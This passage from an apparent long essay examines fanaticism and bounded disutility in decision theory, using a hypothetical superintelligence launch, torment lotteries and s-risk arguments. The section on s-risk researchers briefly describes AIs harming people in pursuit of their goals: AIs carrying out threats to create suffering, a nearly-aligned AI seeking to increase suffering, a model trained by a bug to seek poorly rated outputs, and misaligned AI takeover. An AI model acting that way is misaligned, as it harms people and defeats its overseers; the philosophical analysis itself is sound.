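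Wilkinson's Egyptology objection adapts an old argument about population. If a population is better when its average well-being is higher, a couple deciding whether to have a child would need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived, since this affects whether the child would raise the average. Some ways of rejecting negative fanaticism have a similar consequence. If the total badness of the world has a limit, and the Egyptians suffered enough to bring it close to that limit, further torment adds little badness, so whether to launch superintelligence could depend on the lives of people who died thousands of years ago. Avoiding this requires a principle Wilkinson calls Background Independence, under which adding the same known outcome to two options must not change which is better.

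Even people who accept this principle can have trouble when they are *uncertain* about the past, because of a widely accepted rule for comparing risks called stochastic dominance. For losses, one option is worse than another under this rule if, for every level of badness, it is at least as likely to turn out at least that bad, and for some levels it is more likely.

If launching carries only a one-in-a-million chance of torment, and never launching certainly deprives everyone of 1,360 years of life, neither option stochastically dominates the other on its own. But this can change if we compare totals for the whole history of the world and are very uncertain how much good and bad the past contained. Losing the 1,360 years makes the total worse than a given level only if the past was already almost that bad. If our uncertainty is wide enough, the chance of this is below one in a million at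 every level. A long enough torment has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, and it would make the total worse than that level for almost any past. Never launching then stochastically dominates launching.

Wilkinson's result holds for some Cauchy distributions, which are bell-shaped curves with very heavy tails. The spread of the curve must be at least the certain loss divided by the probability. In the launch example, the certain loss is about $10^{13}$ years of life across eight billion people, so a one-in-a-million risk requires a spread of about $10^{19}$ years. A thousand planets that each supported ten billion people for a million years would have this many years of life. Nobody knows how many inhabited planets there have been, so uncertainty this wide does not seem far-fetched.

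Now suppose all the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley civilization, about which less is known than about Egypt. A government that rejects negative fanaticism could fund years of excavation and find out exactly how good or bad life was there. By Background Independence, it would then conclude that launching was no worse than never launching, whatever the archaeologists found. Until then, stochastic dominance requires it to treat launching as worse, even though it already knows that any possible discovery would make it drop that judgment. Wilkinson calls this the Indology objection and considers it the strongest of his arguments.

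The objection is weaker against people who count only suffering. Russell notes that it needs a past that might have been extremely good as well as extremely bad, but for them no past can be better than one without suffering. They could consistently hold that each extra miserable life adds half as much badness as the one before, so that total badness approaches a limit. Past sufferers would then shrink all the differences between today's options by the same factor, leaving their ranking unchanged. This view satisfies Background Independence and stochastic dominance, but not negative fanaticism.

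Rejecting fanaticism might not be enough to escape it. Beckstead and Thomas consider a person who is unsure which theory of value is true, maximizes expected utility under this uncertainty, and prefers one option to another whenever every theory they take seriously ranks it higher. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies that this person's utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' own functions. If even one of those has no limit, neither does the sum, so a person with slight confidence in one fanatical theory must be fanatical. They could avoid this by following the theory they find most likely, but then they would ignore all the others.

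### When the lottery is worse than any result

Accepting negative fanaticism avoids these problems but creates others. It is difficult to accept only for finite torments. For any certain finite loss and any probability, negative fanaticism implies that some finite torment at that probability is worse than the loss. Endless torment at the same probability must be worse still, so any chance of it outweighs every finite loss. Beckstead and Thomas imagine people in the far future who are almost sure that infinitely good outcomes are impossible, but who still devote nearly all their resources to looking for one instead of building a utopia. People who felt the same way about endless torment might devote nearly everything to preventing it, even if they were almost sure it could never happen.

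Russell objects that the principles behind the arguments for fanaticism contradict each other or fanaticism itself. He uses lotteries like the St. Petersburg game, but with victims of torment instead of dollars. In lottery W, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and if that takes $n$ tosses, there are $2^n$ victims. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but one fewer victim in each outcome, so each has a 1/2 chance of one victim, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven, and so on. W is clearly worse than either of them.

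The trick is in how X and Y depend on the coins. Russell adds a bonus coin. If it lands heads, X has one victim, and Y has twice as many as W, less one. If it lands tails, X and Y change places. The table shows the number of victims. (Russell's own table counts happy lives, and the argument is the same with "better" in place of "worse".)

| | Bonus heads, 1 toss | Bonus heads, 2 tosses | Bonus heads, 3 tosses | Bonus tails, 1 toss | Bonus tails, 2 tosses | Bonus tails, 3 tosses |
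|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Suppose W happens here and an identical W happens in a distant galaxy. By separability, this must be worse than X here and Y there. But X and Y together always have twice as many victims as W, so the two situations have the same total number of victims in every case. If only the number of victims matters, separability and stochastic dominance cannot both be true.

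Russell adapted this proof from *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane. They conclude instead that two gambles with identical probabilities and prizes need not be equally good. Russell finds this untenable, because it would then matter morally which coins someone had tossed.

A defender of the galaxy argument can restrict separability to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, which is all the argument needs. The restricted principle is consistent with stochastic dominance, and Beckstead and Thomas never claimed that separability holds without exception. Russell replies that the natural reason to believe the restricted version is that distant events are irrelevant to our choices, and that this is equally a reason to believe the full version. Since the full version fails, we should also be less confident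 that separability holds in the galaxy case.

The Indology objection has a more serious problem. It assumes that if one option would be no worse than another whatever we discovered, it is no worse now. Negative fanaticism violates this assumption, because it lets us build a lottery over ever longer torments that is worse than every one of its possible results. For someone who follows expected value, a simple example is the torment that might last two years, or four, or eight, and so on. Learning that they would suffer for exactly 1,024 years would be good news compared with facing the lottery, and so would learning any other result.

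Now take two independent lotteries of this kind, the second slightly worse than the first. Before we learn the second lottery's result, we judge it worse than the first. But whatever the result is, it will be finite, so once we learn it, we will judge it no worse than facing the first. Anyone who objects to changing their mind predictably therefore has a reason to reject fanaticism, and Wilkinson's premises are inconsistent.

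Russell finds a weaker route to fanaticism. Background Independence, stochastic dominance, a principle that covers only one possible discovery at a time, and some technical assumptions together imply that at least one of positive and negative fanaticism is true. Suppose each extra happy life halves the remaining distance to a limit on goodness. To keep rankings independent of the past, the same curve has to continue among miserable lives, where each extra life doubles that distance. A one-in-a-trillion chance of 40 miserable lives is then worse than one such life for certain. A gentler curve would need more lives, but it would still have no lower limit. So a person who tries to avoid fanaticism by limiting only goodness may end up with negative fanaticism.

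### Inconsistent preferences and endless bets

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proved that unbounded utilities conflict with simple rules of preference. In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, he suggests that people who keep such utilities may have to stop using probability to represent uncertainty. He later proved a sharper result from four conditions, without calculating expected values.

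- **Unbounded utilities:** there is a series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last.
- **Transitivity:** this is the principle that the devil's offers put in doubt.
- **Intermediate mixtures:** if A is worse than B, then a gamble between them is better than A and worse than B.
- **Weak dominance:** if we replace each part of a gamble with something at least as good, the new gamble is at least as good.

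The proof for torment starts with a series of torments in which a 50% chance of each, and otherwise nothing, is worse than the certainty of the one before it. The next step is to compare two lotteries.

| | No torment | Torment 1 | Torment 2 | Torment 3 | And so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery L | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/27 | 8/81 | … |
| Lottery M | 1/9 | 8/27 | 16/81 | 32/243 | … |

We first replace Torment 1 in L with no torment, which makes L no worse. We then pair the 4/27 chance of Torment 2 with an equal chance of no torment. An even chance of Torment 2 or no torment is worse than getting Torment 1 for certain, so replacing the pair with an 8/27 chance of Torment 1 doesn't make L any worse. Repeating this step for every later torment turns L into M, so L is at least as bad as M. But L is also a 3/4 chance of M and a 1/4 chance of no torment, so by intermediate mixtures L must be less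 bad than M, which is a contradiction.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied to Christiano that many theories give strange results for paradoxical lotteries like the St. Petersburg game. Such results are therefore only weak evidence against unbounded utilities. He suspects that rules developed for finite cases need adjusting when there are infinitely many possibilities, and that some of them should not apply to a lottery that is better than every one of its possible outcomes.

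Christiano answered that at least some of the results are contradictions and not merely strange. He also said that his doubts about unbounded utilities first came from trying to work out how bad it would be if misaligned AI took over the world and how valuable it is to speed up technological progress, rather than from the theorems. With utility roughly proportional to population, he could not find a sensible way to get coherent answers. The diverging case of the launch example, where the answer depends on the band at which we stop counting, shows how this can happen.

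The philosopher Vann McGee argues that unbounded utility also makes people exploitable. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an online essay that defends bounded utility, describes his series of bets. Each bet is favourable on its own, but anyone who takes them all is sure to lose. The same pattern works for torment. In the table, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, the number of tosses determines how long a torment lasts, and a seller offers an endless series of safeguards.

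| | 1 toss | 2 tosses | 3 tosses | 4 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Years of torment at the start | 0 | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| After safeguard 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 21 |
| After safeguard 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| After safeguard 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| After all the safeguards | 1 | 4 | 10 | 22 |

Safeguard 1 adds one year of torment with probability 1/2 and removes three years with probability 1/4, so it cuts expected torment by a quarter of a year. Safeguard 2 cuts it by an eighth of a year, and safeguard 3 by a sixteenth. Someone who wants to minimize expected torment should accept every safeguard, but accepting them all adds one year of torment however the coin lands.

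Nobody can buy infinitely many safeguards, and after any finite number the buyer has reduced the expected torment. McGee concedes that this makes the case theoretical, but he would find it surprising if rationality depended on having only finitely many choices. A reader of the essay makes the more damaging objection that the exploitation requires probabilities that fall slowly enough for the expected total to be infinite. When they fall faster, as when each band of torment is a twentieth as likely as the last, badness can be unbounded without the seller being able to exploit the buyer. Another reader replies that probabilities would fall that fast only under a very strange way of assigning them in advance, and de Blanc's theorem supports the reply for agents that treat every computable world as possible.

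### Tarsney's middle way

Bottomley and Williamson, who replied to Wilkinson's paper in *Ethics* in 2025, are among the philosophers still looking for a way to avoid fanaticism. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), Christian Tarsney argues that rationality requires neither fanaticism nor its opposite.

Against the opposite view, he argues that real choices rarely create a tiny chance from nothing. A vote, for example, slightly raises a candidate's chance from somewhere around 50%. So people who dislike fanaticism should also object to making a fixed sacrifice for a tiny *change* in probability. But nobody can consistently do this in every case. Suppose a man would never give up a day of life to lower the chance of a torment by one in a thousand, however long the torment. Facing certain torment, he refuses to give up a day to make it 99.9% likely. He would also refuse to give up a second day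 to make it 99.8% likely, and so on down to zero. Together, these judgments mean he prefers certain torment to losing 1,000 days. But a million years of torment is obviously worse than losing 1,000 days, so his preferences are circular.

This argument does not prove fanaticism. To get even a weak version of it, Tarsney needs more controversial assumptions, including that a rational person can rank any two options. He prefers to drop that assumption and allow people to have no settled preference between a certain loss and an unlikely disaster.

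In earlier work, which both Russell and Wilkinson discuss, Tarsney proposes that stochastic dominance is the only rule for choosing between risks. Taken alone, the rule is so permissive that it would allow someone to save one life for certain rather than take a 99% chance of saving a billion. But as in the Egyptian case, it becomes much stricter when people are uncertain about the rest of the universe. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that a reasonable person's uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is often enough to require taking the long shot at probabilities down to about one in a billion, and probably well below that.

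By the earlier calculation, a one-in-a-billion chance of torment is decisive only if the uncertainty is on the scale of a million planets, each with ten billion people for a million years. In the diverging case of the launch example, the 21st band, which changed the decision, has a probability of about one in $10^{20}$. For it to be decisive, the uncertainty would have to be on the scale of $10^{17}$ such planets. Whether anyone should be that uncertain is a question for astronomers and biologists. If the answer is no, a government that followed Tarsney's rule would have to refuse to launch given a one-in-a-million chance of a long enough torment, but it could count or ignore the 21st band.

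Russell calls this rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted". At the smallest probabilities, the rule makes it optional, rather than a mistake, to give up 1,360 years for everyone.

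## Does a limit on how bad an outcome can be solve the problem?

Under Tarsney's rule, a government may still have to refuse to launch superintelligence because of a one-in-a-million chance of a long enough torment. A limit on disutility is a more complete remedy, because expected value leads to negative fanaticism only if disutility can grow without limit. A person who accepts a limit can therefore keep using expected value without being fanatical.

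### A function with a limit

A simple bounded disutility function for a torment of $T$ years is

$$D(T) = \frac{B \times T}{T + k},$$

where $B$ is the limit and $k$ is a scale in years. A torment of $k$ years counts for half of $B$, and one of $999k$ years for 99.9% of it. A longer torment always counts as worse, but no finite torment reaches $B$. Endless torment counts as exactly $B$, so even an infinitely long outcome gets a finite number.

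A life-year is one good year of one person's life. Suppose $k$ is 1,000 years and $B$ is a million life-years. The first year of torment cancels about 1,000 life-years, because $B/k$ is 1,000. But no torment, however long, cancels more than a million.

A person may apply the limit to value itself or only to disutility, the number they use in decisions. Beckstead and Thomas call a limit on disutility alone "pure" risk-seeking for losses, because the person would rather gamble on a much worse torment than accept a certain one with the same expected badness. In Buchak's theory, however, the function $r$ already expresses a person's attitude to risk, so a limit on disutility is most naturally a claim about value.

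### The launch example with a limit

In the launch example, $D(T)$ replaces $w \times T$, and launching is better if

$$(1 - x - h) \times 1{,}400 \;-\; h \times D(T) \;>\; 40.$$

With a 10% risk of death and a torment so long that $D(T)$ is almost equal to $B$, $h$ must be below $1{,}220/(1{,}400 + B)$. The table shows the result for four limits. The last column gives the extra extinction risk that would be worth accepting to remove a one-in-a-million chance of such a torment.

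| Limit $B$, in life-years per person | Chance of torment above which launching is worse | Extra extinction risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51% | 1.7 in a million |
| 1 million | 0.12% | 0.07% |
| 1 billion | 1.2 in a million | 71% |
| 1 trillion | 1.2 in a billion | Any |

With a limit of a million life-years on how bad an outcome can be, a one-in-a-million chance of torment isn't enough to rule out the launch, whether the torment lasts a trillion years or forever.

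The limit also deals with the diverging bands, in which each torment is ten times as long as the last and a fifth as likely. With $B$ at a billion and $k$ at 1,000, all the bands together add up to about 731 life-years per person, well below the 1,220 needed to stop the launch. The two shortest bands account for about 680 of those. The 21st band, which reversed the decision when disutility had no limit, now adds about a third of a millisecond.

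But the decision now depends on $B$. Someone who sets it at 1,000 treats endless torment as somewhat worse than losing a 1,400-year life. Someone who sets it at a billion would accept a 71% higher risk of killing everyone to remove a one-in-a-million chance of torment. Choosing $B$ therefore settles how torment compares with extinction, which is a large part of the original disagreement.

Estimating two quantities separately could help a person set $B$, since $B$ equals $k$ multiplied by the number of good years that the first year of torment cancels. Many people could roughly estimate that number of good years. It is much harder to estimate $k$, which is how long a torment must last before it is half as bad as any torment could be.

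One reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an essay defending bounded utility, objects that a limit low enough to affect real decisions seems to ignore how large the numbers are, while a limit as high as Yudkowsky's largest numbers might as well not exist. The essay's author replies that the limit is very far above even the best futures they hope for from superintelligence, though not wildly above them, and that the essay isn't meant to be practical. Kosonen similarly points out that a person with a very high limit isn't fanatical in the strict sense but may still pay a mugger far too much.

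With a modest limit, the sacrifices are small. If $B$ is a million life-years, nobody should give up more than 32 seconds of life to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of torment. If $B$ is a billion, the maximum is about nine hours. A mugger who keeps coming back could still take a lot in total, as Kosonen notes, but he can't raise the maximum for each visit by naming a bigger number.

### Near-certain torment of any length

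The main cost of this remedy appears when the torment is likely. Suppose $k$ is 1,000 years, and compare these two prospects:

- A million years of torment for certain, which counts as $0.999001 \times B$.
- A 99.9% chance of torment of any length, which counts as at most $0.999 \times B$.

The 99.9% chance has the lower disutility, so a person who uses this function should prefer it, even if the torment would last forever. They would accept any increase in the length of the torment in return for one chance in a thousand of avoiding it. This is negative timidity, and it doesn't depend on $B$, because $B$ cancels out of the comparison.

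The same thing happens at moderate probabilities. A certain 1,001 years of torment counts for slightly more than half of $B$, so the person should prefer a coin toss that gives endless torment on heads and nothing on tails. Some people might take that gamble, since they can't imagine enduring even a thousand years of torment. But they would also have to take it on behalf of a stranger or a billion strangers.

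A larger $k$ makes such choices rarer. With $k$ at a billion years, the 99.9% gamble looks better only when the certain torment lasts at least 999 billion years, and the function is nearly linear for torments much shorter than a billion years. But if the first year of torment still cancels 1,000 good years, $B$ rises to a trillion life-years, and a 1.2-in-a-billion chance of torment is enough to stop the launch. Changing $k$ can't improve both results, because multiplying it by a million means that timid choices arise only for torments a million times longer, but also makes the launch decision about a million times more sensitive to small chances of torment.

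### A sentence of 3↑↑↑↑3 years

A case from an online debate is meant to show instead that a limit leads to more sensible choices. A man has a 50% chance of 3↑↑↑↑3 years of torture and a 50% chance of an ordinary life. He can repeatedly shorten the possible torture by 50 years, but each time his possible ordinary life becomes slightly more uncomfortable.

If his disutility grows in proportion to the years, he should accept every reduction, because each one trades a minor discomfort against 50 years of torture, and the two are equally likely. After a million trades, he would have removed 50 million years from a sentence that is still practically 3↑↑↑↑3 years long, and his ordinary life would be miserable. The case's proposer thinks this is clearly a bad trade. Another participant isn't so sure, and thinks a rational person could want it. That seems fair, since 50 million years of torture is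 a great deal to avoid and looks small only beside the rest of the sentence.

If he uses the function above, with $B$ at a million life-years and $k$ at 1,000, he should buy nothing. How much a 50-year reduction is worth to him depends on how long the sentence is.

| Length of sentence | Value of removing 50 years |
|---|---|
| 50 years | 47,600 good years |
| 1 million years | 18 good days |
| 1 billion years | 1.6 good seconds |
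| 3↑↑↑↑3 years | Practically nothing |

This matches the proposer's view of the case, but someone who would gladly save another person from 50 years of torture might find the third row hard to accept.

The proposer later suggested a third kind of function. It gives endless torture a score of 0 and a torture of $n$ years a score of $1 - n\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is infinitesimal (greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number). All the scores lie between 0 and 1, but each year still counts the same, so the man should buy every reduction. He should also bear any finite amount of torture to reduce the chance of endless torture by any ordinary amount, however small. Limiting the scores is therefore not enough. The differences between the scores of finite torments must also be ordinary numbers that shrink as the torments get longer.

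### Limits for each person and for the world

So far $B$ limits how much one person's torment can count, but not the number of victims. Suppose there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that launching leads to the torment of digital minds, and each mind's torment counts for at most a million life-years. Launching gains about $10^{13}$ life-years for the eight billion people alive, so the risk can outweigh the gain if there are more than about $10^{19}$ victims. A reader raised the reverse problem about *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*. An earlier essay in the series had limited only the value of additional people, and the reader pointed out that one person could still have unlimited utility.

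To prevent fanaticism, the limit has to apply to the total suffering in the world, so that $T$ is the sum of everyone's years of torment. New suffering then counts for less if there is already a lot of suffering elsewhere, which is the problem of the distant galaxy and the ancient Egyptians again. Beckstead and Thomas show that this also leads to favoring long shots. They describe a utopia whose historians are nearly certain that the past was good. There, an action that would help a few people if an unlikely conspiracy theory is true may be better than one that would help everyone if it is false.

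The case also works for suffering. Suppose a civilization has good records showing that its past contained $999k$ years of torment, but there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the records are forged and the past was mild. Under the function above, sparing someone a year of torment counts a million times as much if the past was mild. So it is better to rescue one person on condition that the records are forged than to rescue 90 people on condition that they are genuine. This is a problem for anyone who adopted the limit to avoid chasing remote possibilities.

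For people who count only suffering, a different curve removes the influence of a known past. If

$$D(T) = B \times (1 - e^{-T/k}),$$

any known amount of past torment shrinks the differences between today's options by the same factor and leaves their ranking alone, as on the view that each extra miserable life adds half as much badness as the last. But the curve makes the case of the forged records much worse. Sparing someone a year of torment would count $e^{999}$ times as much if the past was mild, so even a minute chance of forgery would decide whom to rescue. The curve also flattens much sooner. With $k$ at 1,000 years, it reaches 99.9% of its limit after about 6,900 years, compared with 999,000 for the earlier function. People who use it should therefore prefer a 99.9% chance of endless torment to a certain 7,000 years.

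### Better for no one and worse for some

Kosonen proves that a limit on the total also conflicts with ex ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect is better overall if, before anyone knows how things will turn out, it is better for some people and at least as good for everyone else. Her proof concerns people who judge an outcome by the sum of everyone's well-being but make decisions with a number that has upper and lower limits.

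One of her examples, adapted to suffering, shows this. Alice must choose between 1,000 years of torment for certain and a coin toss that gives her 2,100 years on heads and none on tails. She evaluates her own torment using the first function, with $k$ set to 1,000 years. The certain torment counts as half of $B$ and the coin toss as 34% of $B$, so she prefers the coin toss. If she were the only person affected by the coin, a government using the same function would also prefer the coin toss.

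Now suppose that, if the coin lands tails, other people will suffer a total of a million years of torment, whatever Alice chooses. The table shows the total years of torment in the world and the expected disutility.

| Alice's choice | Total if heads | Total if tails | Expected disutility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain torment | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 75% of $B$ |
| Coin toss | 2,100 | 1,000,000 | 84% of $B$ |

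The government should now give Alice the certain torment. The coin toss would spare her 1,000 years of torment if the coin landed tails, but those years hardly count in a world that already contains a million years of torment. Alice thinks the certain torment is worse, and the choice affects nobody else, so the government would be choosing an option that is worse for her and better for nobody.

Kosonen argues that no bounded function avoids this. Suppose we can either add one year of suffering to the world for certain or toss a coin to add two years or none. If the certain year is at least as good however much suffering already exists, then each extra year must count for at least as much as the year before it, and disutility has no limit. So any limit on badness makes the coin toss better at some level of existing suffering. Similarly, any limit on goodness makes a certain year of happiness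 better than a coin toss for two years or none at some level of existing happiness. Alice's own attitude to such gambles need not depend on how much other people suffer or enjoy, so in one of these worlds the decision will go against her preference.

A limit on how bad an outcome can be conflicts with a famous argument for utilitarianism. Harsanyi's theorem says that if individuals and society all follow expected utility theory, and society respects ex ante Pareto, then social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. If the number of people has no limit, an equally weighted sum has no limit either, so someone who wants to limit social utility must reject a premise, namely ex ante Pareto. Even if physics set a maximum population, the sum could be so large that a person would still need to depart from ex ante Pareto to avoid choices that look fanatical.

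Kosonen concludes that this undermines bounded utility as an alternative to fanaticism. But she also finds that ignoring tiny probabilities violates the same principle, so the result doesn't favour one remedy over the other. Judging the world by average well-being would avoid the violation if each person's utility has a limit. However, that view implies that adding miserable people to the world can be better than adding happy ones.

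How much this matters probably depends on why someone accepts ex ante Pareto. If they think morality is about what is good for each person, Alice's case is a very serious objection to the limit. If they think a government should care about how total outcomes are distributed across possible futures, they may already expect it to overrule individuals sometimes. Views that give priority to the worst off also violate ex ante Pareto when they evaluate final outcomes.

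### Being unsure about the limit

Nobody knows what $B$ should be, so a careful decision-maker might spread their confidence over several values. Suppose someone is 99% confident that $B$ is a million life-years and 1% confident that it is a billion. Their weighted average is about 11 million, and 10 million of this comes from the billion. The smallest chance of torment that would stop a launch then falls from 0.12% to about 0.011%.

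The average can be infinite even though every possible $B$ is finite. This happens, for example, if each tenfold increase in $B$ is a fifth as likely as the last.

A person might also be unsure whether there is a limit at all. Suppose they are 99.9% confident in a limit of a million life-years, and 0.1% confident that there is no limit and each year of torment cancels one good year. If the chance of torment is one in a million, launching becomes worse than not launching once the torment lasts about 1.22 trillion years. Without any belief in a limit, the critical length was 1.22 billion years, so being nearly certain of a limit makes it a thousand times longer but does not remove it.

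This calculation assumes that the two theories measure badness on the same scale, which a critic could deny. The argument that Beckstead and Thomas make about uncertainty between theories needs no such assumption. If an expected-utility maximizer respects every ranking on which their theories agree, Harsanyi's theorem, with theories in place of people, makes their utility function

$$u = \alpha_1 u_1 + \alpha_2 u_2 + \dots + \alpha_n u_n,$$

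where $u_1$ to $u_n$ are the theories' utility functions and every weight $\alpha$ is greater than zero. The theorem doesn't say how large the weights are, but even a tiny weight on one fanatical theory leaves the sum without a limit. (In rare cases, an opposing theory might cancel it out.)

A defender of limits can reply that the limit must apply to the weighted average itself, the number the person finally uses. The person could calculate the average and then apply a bounded function to it. This avoids fanaticism, but the person must then sometimes choose an option that every theory they take seriously ranks as worse. Suppose all of those theories count each year of torment equally. They would then all rank a certain 1,000 years above a coin toss between 2,100 years and none. With $k$ at 1,000, the person would choose the coin toss. Alice's case has the same conflict, with people in place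 of theories.

The two results have the same source, which makes the reply easier to accept than it seems. Someone who limits the world's total disutility has already agreed to override individuals even when they are unanimous, so they have less reason to object to overriding unanimous theories. But they can't also claim that their choices respect every theory they find credible.

Some philosophers, known as normative externalists, think that what people should do doesn't depend on their beliefs about morality. If they are right, there may be no interesting rules for combining moral theories. A trimmed average, one of the methods Szabo and colleagues studied, does combine theories, but it would drop one held with only 0.1% confidence. This ignores tiny probabilities, in this case probabilities that a theory is true.

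### Limiting only the good

Many people find a limit on goodness easier to accept than a limit on badness. The thousandth year of a happy life may well matter less than the first, but the thousandth year of torment seems as bad as any other. In Bostrom's later models, extra good years add less and less value. The strength of this effect, 0.26 on a standard scale of risk aversion, comes from health economics research.

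Applying the same curve to his simplest model makes a life of 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times. The highest acceptable risk of death falls from 97.1% to about 93%. If each year of torment still counts in full, and cancels one good year of an ordinary 40-year life, a one-in-a-million chance of torment rules out the launch when the torment would last more than about 460 million years, compared with 1.22 billion without the curve.

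Each extra year on his curve adds less value, but the total still grows without limit. A true limit on goodness would have a larger effect. Without limits, a long enough paradise can outweigh any given torment, but if only goodness is limited, no paradise can make up for a sufficiently long torment at the same probability. Limiting goodness alone therefore doesn't prevent negative fanaticism, and it removes the only thing that could have offset it, the possibility of unlimited goodness.

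The reverse combination is also unlikely to satisfy people who want a limit in order to avoid absurd choices. Suppose badness has a limit of a million life-years and goodness has none. Launching could then be the right choice even with a 99.9% chance of endless torment, if the remaining 0.1% were a chance for everyone to live a billion years. The expected gain is a million life-years, slightly more than the expected loss of 999,000 from torment plus the 40 given up by launching.

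Someone who wants to avoid both kinds of fanaticism needs a limit on how good an outcome can be as well as on how bad. They then can't use the exponential curve to make a known past irrelevant, because if that curve continues from suffering into happiness, goodness grows without limit. This is how Russell's result, that some natural principles imply at least one kind of fanaticism, applies to the functions in this section.

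### Reasons to believe in a limit

Most of the considerations so far count against limits on disutility, yet such limits are standard in decision theory. Kosonen says this is because they follow from the usual axioms of expected utility theory, at least if a lottery may have infinitely many outcomes. The important axiom is Continuity, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

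People who accept the continuity axiom and rank prospects by expected utility must accept a limit on disutility. Without a limit, we could build a lottery C over ever worse torments, lasting two years, or four, or eight, and so on, with infinite expected disutility. Let A be no torment and B a headache. Continuity requires that a small enough chance of C, with A otherwise, be better than the headache. But any chance of C, however small, has infinite expected disutility and so is worse than the headache.

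Continuity is open to doubt. Someone who would refuse any chance of endless torment, however small, violates it, but their preferences may be consistent. Some regard the axiom as a mathematical convenience. Others defend it, and the rest of the axioms, by showing that people who violate them will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off.

Kosonen describes such a series for fanatics, which can be restated for torment. A woman faces a lottery over ever longer torments. For a small fee, a trader lets her switch to an independent lottery whose torments are each a year shorter, and she agrees. The coins for her original lottery are then tossed, and they would have given her 1,025 years. The new lottery's result is still unknown and its expected length is infinite, so she pays a second fee to switch back. She ends up with the torment she would have had without trading,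 and has paid two fees. This requires only two trades, unlike McGee's bets, but it also requires a lottery with infinitely many outcomes. If her disutility had a limit, she would know in advance which results would make her want to switch back, and could compare the trades sensibly.

The other argument for a limit is more personal. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes trying to imagine an ideal utopia and its opposite. Each further improvement or deterioration matters less than the last, as though the imagined world were approaching a best or worst possible state. Someone who cared only about the number of paperclips would not experience this, because they could always improve a world by adding more. The author finds this argument more persuasive than McGee's proof as a description of their own values, and wants to know how many other people would report the same experience.

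One commenter thinks the feeling could come from the way people get used to pleasures, and that badness might still be unlimited. Another asks what happens to a person who gets close to the maximum. That person would have to care less and less about each new thing, until nothing was worth doing. Similarly, someone in a world full of torment would no longer see much reason to prevent more of it.

Most people can't picture the difference between a million and a billion years of torment, and experiments have found that untrained intuition does very badly when large numbers of people are involved. Beckstead and Thomas mention this as a reason to distrust the feeling that fanaticism is absurd. It is equally a reason to distrust the feeling that dystopias stop getting worse, because a person's sense of horror may stop growing long before the suffering does.

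## Do arguments about suffering risks depend on open-ended tails?

Most people who work on s-risks argue that some very bad futures are likely enough, and bad enough, to deserve more attention than they get. They don't talk about torments of $10^{20}$ years, but their critics suspect that their arguments depend on the longest torments anyway.

If a critic persuades an advocate of s-risk research that some dystopia is far less likely than she thought, the advocate can reply by describing one a million times worse. Her conclusion survives unless the new dystopia is a million times less likely than she first thought the old one was, and nobody has evidence precise enough to show that. In the diverging case of the launch example, the 21st band alone reversed the decision. If s-risk arguments work this way, their conclusions depend on the part of the distribution people know least about. The arguments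 may also be biased, since anyone who imagines the worst possible outcome and then looks for ways it could happen will probably overrate the ones they find.

### What s-risk researchers argue

Baumann (2020) writes in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* that the case for this focus rests on three beliefs: that the long-term future matters most, that preventing severe suffering deserves priority over other goals, and that the best way to reduce future suffering is to prevent particularly bad outcomes. He calls the last belief the worst-case focus.

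In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) names the three kinds of s-risk introduced earlier "incidental" (by-products), "agential" (deliberate harms) and "natural" (the rest). An AI might cause an incidental s-risk by running huge numbers of detailed simulations to learn about human psychology, if the simulated people suffered. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) gives another example, "suffering subroutines", useful parts of a larger program that resemble the brain's pain processes closely enough to suffer.

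An agential s-risk could arise if two AIs in conflict threatened to create suffering and one carried out its threat. DiGiovanni also describes a "near miss". An AI with no interest in human welfare has little reason to cause suffering for its own sake, but an AI whose training almost succeeded might care a great deal about suffering and try to increase it instead of reducing it. OpenAI once had a harmless case of this, when a bug trained a language model to seek out outputs that people rated poorly instead of avoiding them.

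Strictly speaking, AI can't cause a natural s-risk. The closest AI example is a civilization with very capable AI that could relieve the suffering of animals on other planets but doesn't. Baumann finds natural s-risks less worrying than other kinds because astronomers have seen no sign of alien life.

In their Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Althaus and Gloor argue that a powerful AI without compassion would cause suffering if even one activity it found useful involved suffering. They cite natural selection as a precedent, since it has no concern for animals and has produced vast misery. They acknowledge in a footnote that an indifferent process might also create pleasure by accident.

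To explain the worst-case focus, Baumann compares a future with no severe suffering, one with about as much as the present, and one with an astronomical amount. Someone with this focus thinks the gap between the last two is so large that preventing the astronomical future should come first, even though it is less likely.

### Which steps need unlimited badness

This comparison requires only a large gap in severity. If the future that resembles the present has a 50% chance and the astronomical one has a chance of one in 1,000, the astronomical future accounts for more expected suffering if it is more than 500 times as bad. Baumann reserves the term s-risk for suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's, so this condition is easy to meet. He also notes that the argument requires only a class of plausible futures significantly worse than the suffering of wild animals on Earth,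 not very extreme scenarios.

If the chance were one in a trillion, the astronomical future would have to be 500 billion times as bad as the present. An advocate has to assume unlimited badness only when claiming that the argument works however small the probability is.

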